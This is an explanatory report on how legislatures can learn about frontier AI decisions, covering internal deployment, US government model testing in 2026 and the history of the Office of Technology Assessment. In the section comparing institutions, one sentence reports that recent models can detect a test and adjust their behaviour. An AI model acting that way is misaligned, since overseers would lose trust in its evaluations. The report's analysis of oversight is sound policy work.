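# Independent institutions that inform legislatures about frontier AI development

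## What legislatures cannot see, and what an information-only institution does

Institutions that inform legislatures about frontier AI collect facts about the most capable general-purpose AI models and report them to elected lawmakers. They cannot approve or forbid what anyone does with those models. Legislatures have long had similar bodies for other subjects. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, gives the US Congress budget figures that do not come from the president. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalents are government testing units, expert panels and private auditors, and most of these answer to someone other than a legislature.

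A few companies, called developers here, train frontier models and decide when to use and release them. The executive, meaning the government of the day and its agencies, has begun to take part in some of those decisions. Legislators often learn of a decision after it has taken effect, or learn only part of it.

### From training run to release

Developers build a frontier model in stages. During pre-training, a large cluster of computers adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. Post-training then refines the model for particular kinds of work, often through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific review of that name, capability improvements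 come increasingly from post-training. A legislator who asks only about pre-training would therefore miss a growing source of these improvements.

Staff test a model during development and often use it inside the company before any customer sees it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have permissions that no outside customer gets, such as launching training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more widely, to include models already on sale if the company also uses them for privileged tasks such as AI research or maintaining its core infrastructure.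 The choice of definition matters for reporting laws because, under the narrower one, a model stops counting as internal on the day of its release, even if its most sensitive work continues inside the company.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counted 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour in its research organisation.

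A development decision is a choice at any of these stages. A legislator might want to know of:

- the start or continuation of a large training run, including the computing power, the data and the training objectives
- internal use of a model: which tasks it performs, how long it runs without human steering, and what share of its changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- a release, and the results of the safety tests that preceded it
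- a restriction or withdrawal, and who keeps access afterwards
- a pause, what prompted it, and what has to be true before work resumes.

The public notices when a company releases a model, but the decision to release comes late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) drew attention to the risks of developing and testing capable models internally. A pause can be just as hard to see from outside. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company chose to stop certain frontier training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. It also chose to hold back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of its Astra model for longer, and to restart a large one on 28 August 2026.

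### Two gaps

Information about such decisions has to cross two gaps before a legislature can use it, first from the developer to the executive and then from the executive to the legislature. Companies also publish some information, which lawmakers can read directly.

Kwon and Casper describe the information gap between AI developers and the executive branch. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Models deployed only inside the company don't get this outside scrutiny, so officials cannot reliably determine which systems exist, what they can do or whether staff follow the stated safety protocols. By contrast, US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. Kwon and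 Casper call the AI problem circular because officials need information to oversee developers, but would need oversight powers to compel developers to provide it.

For now, governments often rely on developers to volunteer information about frontier AI, and the developers choose whom to brief. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra over its cyber capabilities, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

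Most proposals for closing this gap send the information to the executive. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report on current and upcoming training runs only to government actors, and share reports on risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. The American recipients it names are all executive bodies or agencies, among them the National Security Council and the Federal Trade Commission. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, likewise proposes that a government agency receive system descriptions, usage policies and the results of dangerous-capability tests. Charnock and colleagues would publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. There is good reason for this caution, since a detailed account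 of a model's safeguards could help someone evade them.

A law that requires developers to brief an executive agency in confidence can have the side effect of widening the executive information advantage, which is what the executive knows about a matter that the legislature does not know and cannot readily find out. Suppose that ten facts about a model matter for policy, and that the executive knows two of them and the legislature knows one of those two. If the briefings raise the executive's total to eight while the legislature still knows one, the advantage grows from one fact to seven. Officials can then choose which of the seven to mention when they defend a budget or oppose a bill.

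Administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments while it went on testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Later in 2026, the administration declined to produce key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Governments' own use of AI may also put legislatures at a disadvantage. Franklin De Vrieze argues in the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance* that executives equipped with AI analysis will pull further ahead of parliaments that lack it.

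Reporting to the executive is still useful, because a legislature can demand a document from an agency only if the agency has it. But lawmakers are mistaken if they treat the information gap between developers and the executive as the whole problem.

### Why a less informed principal oversees badly

Political scientists analyse oversight with the principal-agent model, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent and cannot watch everything the agent does. *The Bureaucracy*, Magazinnik's lecture for an MIT course, describes two consequences. Under moral hazard, the agent behaves worse after the deal is made, as a driver may take more risks after buying insurance. Under adverse selection, the agent exploits information that it had from the start and the principal lacked. A legislature in this position has trouble telling whether a bad result came from bad luck or bad work, so it may punish,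 reward or fund the wrong thing.

The delegation model fits the information gap between the executive and the legislature well, because legislatures do delegate tasks to agencies. It fits AI developers less well, because a private company training an AI system is not carrying out a task that a parliament gave it, and has no duty to report to the parliament unless a law creates one.

Max Weber, the German sociologist, thought that agencies would deliberately protect their information advantage over legislatures. In a passage that Harper's printed as *Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009), he called the "official secret" bureaucracy's own invention and held that bureaucracy welcomes a poorly informed, and hence powerless, legislature. Later scholars disagreed about how serious this problem is. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that assumes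 expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, so delegating authority means giving it up, and another that assumes oversight is enough to contain the problem.

McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) makes the best-known case for the more hopeful view. It distinguishes two ways of watching an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature inspects on its own initiative by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and relies on them to complain when something goes wrong. The paper argues that legislators prefer alarms because patrols take time and effort and may turn up matters that no voter cares about, whereas alarms bring complaints from constituents who will be grateful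 for help. It concludes that Congress had chosen to rely on fire alarms rather than neglected oversight.

Magazinnik cites an objection to this from the political scientist Rachel Potter, who sees a less rigid hierarchy. In Potter's view, agencies respond to the procedures that legislators impose and have the advantage of moving first.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, has a more basic problem with frontier AI, because it works only if somebody outside the company can notice that something is wrong. People harmed by a released model can complain, but nobody outside the company is in a position to complain about an internal deployment or a training run. Employees are, so legal protection for them serves as an alarm inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, protects certain whistleblowers, while New York's RAISE Act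 does not. Otherwise, overseeing decisions made before release seems to require patrols, in which the overseer looks for problems directly. Few legislators have the time or technical training to conduct them, which is the practical case for an institution that does so on their behalf.

### The information-only mandate

An information-only mandate is a legal or agreed remit to collect, analyse and report information, with no power to approve, forbid or order. If a developer planned to release a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, a regulator could apply safety rules to the release and fine the company for breaking them. A licensing body could withhold permission, and a court could rule on the release's legality if someone with standing brought a case. An information-only institution could examine the test results, check them against other evidence and report its findings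 to the legislature, but others would decide whether the release went ahead. It might also provide a technology assessment, which is a structured analysis of the likely effects and the policy options.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which has three requirements: an actor's conduct must be observable, a competent forum must be able to make the actor justify it, and the forum must be able to impose consequences. An information-only institution helps make conduct observable and gives the forum better questions to ask. The power to impose consequences stays with the legislature, the executive and the courts.

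The main argument for an institution that only reports is that it leaves decisions to legislators, who must answer for them. Voters can remove legislators, and in most systems they can remove governments, but they cannot remove a panel of experts. The institution's errors are also easier to undo, since others can rebut a wrong finding, whereas a wrong prohibition may stop useful work for months. The institution still has influence, though. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) argues that even institutions that merely coordinate the work of others can shape, sometimes inadvertently, which governance efforts gain prominence. The same applies to an institution that chooses what to investigate.

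Critics answer that information without power may change nothing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a recent example. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos, an Anthropic model, days before the model went offline under US export controls, yet its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome. No one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. But CAISI's findings went to other parts of the executive branch, so the example doesn't show what a legislature would have done with them.

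Evidence from outside AI is more encouraging. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* argues that congressional oversight has a significant effect on how US agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. One plausible reason is that agencies know Congress can cut their budgets or change the statutes that govern them. If so, information matters largely because the people who receive it have these powers. An information-only institution lacks them, but the legislators who read its reports have them, at least over agencies. Legislators have less power over private developers and usually need to pass a new law to exercise it.

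In a given case, the argument in favour is stronger if a legislature amended a bill, moved money or pressed a witness on a point that it could not have known without the institution's work, or if officials began to state their own figures more carefully because someone would check them. Accurate reports that arrived in time but did not change decisions would support the critics. Either kind of evidence can mislead. A legislator may cite a report to support a decision she has already made, and a developer that behaves better because it expects scrutiny may leave no trace of the change.

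### Comparing institutions

Four questions make very different institutions comparable:

- What is its mandate? A body may report on agencies, on companies, or on a technology in general, and its founding document may or may not name the legislature as a recipient.
- What can it obtain? An access right is a legal entitlement to documents, data, models or staff testimony. Access that the holder grants by choice can end when the findings become unwelcome. Even full access has limits: Rost notes that recent models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour, a problem that possession of the weights and training logs does not resolve.
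- Who controls publication? Someone other than the authors may be able to delay, edit or suppress a report. Congress has at times required agencies to report to it without prior clearance by the White House for this reason.
- Did it reduce the executive's information advantage? The test is whether the legislature gained visibility, meaning that it could learn that a decision was under way, on what evidence and with what result, in time to respond.

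The answers may depend on whether the information goes to legislators in confidence or to the public. A confidential report can describe security weaknesses and trade secrets, but a member who has read it may be unable to quote it in debate, show it to an outside expert or explain a vote to constituents. A public report has to omit these details, but it informs the journalists, researchers and interest groups on whom fire-alarm oversight depends.

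An institution can keep informing Congress after it stops informing the public. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office still sends Congress annual reports, which it has a legal duty to publish online. Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes how the office moved the collection behind a login that requires a Defense Department access card. An official cited the danger that adversaries would use AI to profile US military vulnerabilities. Reporting to Congress can also be interrupted. 1news.az's *U.S. intelligence agencies have reduced the sharing of intelligence with Congress*, relaying a Reuters investigation, describes how the office of the Director of National Intelligence twice temporarily stopped providing reports to Congress, after military operations in June 2025 and January 2026.

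Reporting delay is the number of days between an event and the first time the legislature can learn of it. The count starts on the day the event happens or the decision takes effect, even if an agency hears of it later. It stops at the first public statement or the first delivery to the legislature, whichever comes sooner. If only a few members receive a confidential briefing, there are two figures, one for those members and one for everyone else. If the starting date is unknown, the result is a minimum.

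OpenAI's training pause is one example. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the company's announcement on 18 August. The two-week pause was over by then, so it must have begun by 4 August, and the delay in informing legislators was at least 14 days, unless a committee heard privately. Axios had mentioned a pause in Astra's development on 7 August, so an attentive lawmaker could have learned that part 11 days before the announcement.

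Statutory deadlines usually cover only part of the time it takes for information to reach a legislature. Kwon and Casper list a deadline for incident reports of 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act, along with quarterly summaries on internal use. Developers send these to the state's executive, which reports to the legislature on a separate schedule. If an agency hears of an incident on day 15 and reports to its legislature once a year, the full delay can reach 380 days.

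## US government model testing behind closed doors

In 2026, officials in the US executive branch had test results on frontier models that Congress and the public did not have. Some developers had been giving the government early access to their models since the Biden administration, under voluntary agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. In June 2026, an executive order set up a separate, classified process for testing cyber capabilities. Within days, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing.

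### Voluntary agreements and public reports

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. CAISI therefore had access only with the developers' consent, and its findings on unreleased American models stayed within the executive branch unless someone chose to publish them.

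CAISI did publish some of its work. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites two evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The first, dated 30 September 2025, reported shortcomings and security risks in DeepSeek's models, and the second, dated 1 May 2026, covered a newer model, V4 Pro. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation, because anyone can download the models' weights. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate", according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026).

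These reports showed legislators how Chinese models compared with American ones and where the Chinese models were unsafe. They had little bearing on development decisions at American companies, which Congress could most easily regulate.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had nearly signed an earlier version in May, with a 90-day review window, but withdrew it over concerns that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China, as Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, recount. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

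1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a set of secret standard tests, to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The agencies set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
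3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality and intellectual property apply.
5. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who will have early access, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

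Under the text, the 30-day review period in step 4 comes before release to the trusted partners, who may use a model well before the public does. The executive could therefore finish its review before anyone outside the company and the government knew the model was ready. News reports often describe the period instead as the 30 days before public release.

The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the lead agencies to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST. The order also states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

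The order directs the agencies to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but it contains nothing about reporting to Congress, such as a schedule for telling legislators how many models the government has reviewed or what it found. It doesn't forbid such reports, and an executive order could not remove Congress's powers to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. But committees have to know what to ask for before they can use these powers.

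Existing appropriations funded the new work. A Congressional Research Service briefing noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the new software vulnerability clearinghouse it was to lead, and that the resources for developing the benchmarks were unclear. A budget request would have given the appropriations committees an early chance to question officials about the programme. The briefing also noted that the order did not define "covered frontier model", and that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

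### The halt to public reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which retells the Journal's report, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep evaluating models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

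The evidence for the instruction is fairly thin. Other coverage, such as Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), relays an earlier report without independently confirming it. It is better established that the centre stopped publishing its research, which the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) stated as fact in November. If officials gave the instruction after the order was signed, as most accounts suggest, Congress could learn of it within seven days, but only because people inside the government had talked to a reporter.

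The agencies then kept the framework secret too. They finished it in early August, about when it was due, and the White House indicated that it would not publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government first responded with 132 pages of records, with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had taken part in the discussions. The administration later refused to produce key documents in the same dispute.

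CAISI was also short of leadership and money. In April its new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lost the post after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. These problems left CAISI poorly placed to argue with the White House over what it could publish.

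The halt was not complete. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which publishes much of its work, released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyber exploits or conduct offensive cyber operations. NIST posted the assessment on its website, so officials were evidently willing to publish at least one finding about a model's cyber capabilities after June.

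This may be because the June instruction was narrower than reported, because it exempted Chinese models, or because a British partner was involved. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP described a more limited gap, citing reports that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on censorship and propaganda. In any of these cases, Congress could still learn something from CAISI about Chinese models, but nothing in the Kimi K3 assessment suggests that Congress could learn about unreleased American ones.

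A second exception came through a private company, Scale AI. In late October, it published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a dangerous use. The results are useful to legislators, though they came from Scale rather than the centre.

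### The Anthropic suspension

The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show how much a member of Congress could establish about a single decision.

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced cyber capabilities, and at first limited access to a small group of companies and organisations that would look for security flaws. On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, gives this sequence in its summary of a 31 July Congressional Research Service report.

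The executive branch knew why it had acted and why it reversed the decision 18 days later. It probably had its own test results, since CAISI seems to have tested Mythos shortly before the shutdown. Members of Congress had press coverage and Anthropic's public description of the model.

The restriction was easy to discover because the models stopped working for everyone. Tech Policy Press, a website on technology and democracy, published an analysis of the recall on 13 June, so the reporting delay was at most one day. The department had restricted access only by foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to cut off those users and keep serving the rest, the order might have been harder for a legislator to notice.

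The reasons were much harder to find out. Congress's own researchers gave the episode one clause in their briefing of 9 July, 27 days after it began and nine days after it ended, saying that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model. The report of 31 July, 49 days after the order, made clear that the government had restricted foreign nationals' access and that the company had withdrawn the models from Americans too. The distinction matters to a member who wants to know whom to question about the shutdown. The report also noted that some analysts had criticised the reversal for its lack of transparency.

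The episode ended before legislators had a careful official account of it, though some members may have learned more in private briefings. Without a briefing, a legislator could not have known what the government's tests found, how dangerous a model had to be before the department would act, or what changed between 12 and 30 June, and so could not have judged whether the restriction was too harsh or was lifted too early.

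A second case followed almost at once. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July, according to press reports quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its claim about OpenAI's motives is an inference, though a reasonable one. In this case, too, a company gave the first public account of the government's role, and one that preferred good relations with the White House could have kept quiet.

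### The case for secrecy

There are good security reasons for keeping some of this confidential, and Ferren and Nguyen, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, set out the main ones. Ferren describes the order as an attempt to give defenders time to use a powerful model before attackers have anything similar. If a test shows that a model can break into a common type of industrial control software, the operators of that software need time to fix it. If a public report named the weakness, attackers would know where to look, and might learn which company's model was worth stealing.

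Nguyen argues that officials depend on honest exchange with the companies that build frontier models, because at first only those companies can see what the models can do. A company that expects its worst results to appear in a public report may share less or leave a voluntary scheme. Publication could therefore reduce what the executive branch learns without giving Congress any more information.

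Some of the administration's critics accept much of this. The Center for American Progress wrote that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Senator Ted Budd endorsed a role for the NSA. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory reviews, has argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

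However, the security benefit may not last long. Ferren expects other models to match Mythos's capabilities soon, and notes that researchers have already used models with public weights to find vulnerabilities in the same way. He also points out that flaws are often easier to find than to fix, because under-resourced bodies such as school districts and water plants struggle to install the fixes. If defenders gain only a few months, the case for withholding a test result weakens after that, and a fixed date for declassification would fit the argument better than an indefinite halt.

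The administration has also withheld more than this argument justifies. An attacker gains little from knowing that the government reviewed six models last year, or that one review lasted 22 days. Congress can also be told about classified results. Its members receive classified briefings on other subjects, and both chambers have intelligence committees that routinely handle such material. Concern about foreign adversaries is a reason to control how results reach legislators, but it doesn't explain why the order makes no provision for informing them.

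The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has shown how to publish a sensitive finding without the dangerous details. In November 2026 it reported that four popular chatbots had helped its investigators plan attacks, but it withheld the prompts and did not say which model gave which answers, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

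### Two letters and a proposal

Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, 17 days after the first report of the halt. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models through its public work. He asked the administration to let CAISI continue its mission alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible".

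Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific justification for three reported actions:

- the removal of Burns and Fall, although his own letter elsewhere describes Fall as having resigned
- CAISI's removal of documents about its model-testing agreements with companies
- the block on publishing model assessments.

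He also asked how the department would respond to the security weaknesses in Kimi K3, how it would manage the risks of Chinese open-weight models without a permanent CAISI director, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He wanted answers by 1 September.

The letters show that concern about the halt crossed party lines, and how hard it is to ask good questions without inside knowledge. Members focused both letters on Chinese models, where CAISI's earlier reports let them know specifically what they were no longer getting. They did not request the government's test results for American models or a classified briefing on the Anthropic decision. Several senators wrote separately to ask about the secret framework, according to the Center for American Progress, which also called for hearings and mandatory disclosure whenever the government restricts a model.

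*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) offers the most detailed alternative to full secrecy. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable. She would keep the specific technical findings classified but make public the existence, length and outcome of the reviews. The government would publish yearly statistics, send Congress unclassified summaries, and promptly announce and explain any restriction that resulted from a review. If the reviewing agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would trigger a new vote on the scheme.

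De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades the US government kept its methods of assessment secret but published the technical limits that brought a product under its rules, such as the key length of encryption software, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them.

In June, the proposed notice would have given every member of Congress the official reasons for restricting Anthropic's models while the restriction was still in force. It would have helped less with GPT-5.6, where the government made a request and the company agreed. Officials could say that no restriction had occurred, so the duty to give notice would need to cover requests too. Yearly statistics would arrive too late to affect any particular decision, but they would show whether reviews were getting longer or refusals more common.

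Another risk, which De Mooy does not discuss, is that even a bare statistic could identify a company, because so few build frontier models. If the government reported one restricted model in a quarter when only one developer had delayed a release, readers would know whose model it was. Reporting once or twice a year would reduce this problem, as would giving the details to the intelligence committees in confidence.

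Congress could not tell from numbers and outcomes whether the tests were any good. To check that, someone outside the reviewing agencies would have to examine the methods and at least some of the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related argument that people should not have to accept AI outputs on trust in institutions alone.

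Some pending bills would address parts of this. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the NSA mandatory access to covered models and to information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. This would close much of the information gap between developers and the executive, but it could also widen the executive's information advantage over Congress unless Congress adds a duty to report.

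### Since the letters

No public answer to either letter is known. On 8 November, more than two months after Khanna's deadline, Associated Press reported that members of Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped. It mentioned no reply, and the White House did not respond to its specific questions about the centre. Regular publication had not resumed.

The centre had moved closer to the president. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an order of 29 September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political staff would alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others thought the connection might bring the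 centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, and if the centre gained funding but shared its results only with the White House, Congress would fall further behind.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The group has 120 days to make recommendations on cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, and to review how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its recommendations could improve what companies tell the government. But the group is an executive body, and Clayton's intelligence office has twice interrupted its own reports to Congress. Amos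 Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the appointments treat model safety as a security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy.

On 3 December, members of the administration's task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the president. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither commitment involves a report to Congress.

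Congress may press harder in 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and their committees. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's chatbot tests, is due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee. She has said one of its first hearings will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure.

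## The Office of Technology Assessment and its successor in the Government Accountability Office

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an agency of Congress that opened in 1974 and closed in 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. A Senate committee could ask it for a study of an unfamiliar technology before holding a hearing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency whose investigators tested four chatbots in 2026, now does part of the same work. OTA's mandate was only to provide information, and its most disputed studies dealt with a secret military programme that the president himself had proposed. Those studies are a good test of how much a legislature's own experts can find out and publish when the executive holds most of the evidence.

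### An agency independent of the president

*Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) attributes OTA's creation mainly to Congress's growing mistrust of the executive branch. Members voting on antiballistic missiles, a supersonic airliner and the future of the Apollo space programme depended on the administration for most of their technical information. Representative Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed the agency in 1967 as a way to anticipate the harm new technologies might do. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) argues that the wish for independent advice counted for more than this original aim. Congress then kept such tight control that OTA mostly answered requests and did little to watch for new dangers.

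*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* placed OTA under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, with OTA's director as a non-voting member. The chair alternated between the two chambers. A committee chairman could request an assessment, alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start one, and so could the director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not.

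The Act required executive departments and agencies to supply information, estimates, statistics and technical help directly to OTA when it asked. It also let the board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which required at least one vote from each party. The Act's wording did not limit subpoenas to the government, so they could reach private companies.

The Act set no penalty for an agency that refused to help OTA, and OTA apparently never used its subpoena power, according to Keiper. OTA could not operate laboratories or test facilities, but it could hire outside organisations that had them.

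OTA gave its assessments to the committees that had requested them, and could publish them unless security laws forbade it or its board withheld material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, such as trade secrets. In practice, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, Congress and the public got finished reports at the same time. No executive official had to approve a report, but the executive branch still decided what information was secret.

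### How OTA made an assessment

Warner (1984), in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, describes the procedure in detail. He wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and disliked OTA's work on missile defence, but he thought its quality controls as careful as those of GAO and the Congressional Budget Office. A typical assessment went as follows:

1. OTA staff discussed possible subjects with committee staff, and often suggested them. The committee then made a formal request.
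2. OTA screened the proposal and the board approved it, usually without much debate, because members' aides had settled any disagreements beforehand.
3. A small team planned the study and recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups.
4. The team collected data and contracted out large parts of the work. The panel met about three times to criticise it.
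5. As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers, including the agencies concerned, commented on a draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept.
6. The director approved the final text and sent it to the board, which usually took about two weeks to do the same.

An assessment cost about $500,000 on average. Warner put the time at one to two years, and Keiper at 18 to 24 months.

OTA's reports set out policy options without recommending one, which annoyed some legislators who wanted clear advice. Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the main scholarly study of OTA, treats this neutrality as a strategy for survival. A president's adviser has one superior and gains little by contradicting him, but OTA worked for committees and members who disagreed with one another, so taking sides would have lost it support it needed.

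OTA's early years had shown the danger of board members exerting political control over the office. Members placed their own aides on its staff, and in 1977 a Republican resigned from the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, insisted on controlling appointments, even after a senator threatened to halve OTA's budget.

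By March 1995 OTA had 190 employees and an annual budget of $21.97 million, as AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reported. Over its lifetime it produced about 750 publications, including short papers and workshop proceedings.

Some of OTA's reports clearly affected decisions. A study that a committee requested in 1983 found no scientific basis for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress restricted employers' use of them. In 1994, OTA examined the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers. It judged the upgrade sound but found that officials had not thought enough about how staff would use the machines. Keiper writes that Congress saved several hundred million dollars by working from OTA's options. Legislators could question an agency's technical plan without relying on the agency's own account. But Bimber, whom Keiper quotes, wrote that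 OTA typically helped committees frame issues and did not visibly swing votes.

### The missile-defence studies

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research ways of shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Newspapers called it Star Wars. Much of the work was secret, and the officials who assessed its prospects for Congress were also asking Congress to pay for it. OTA published studies of the programme in 1984, 1985 and 1988.

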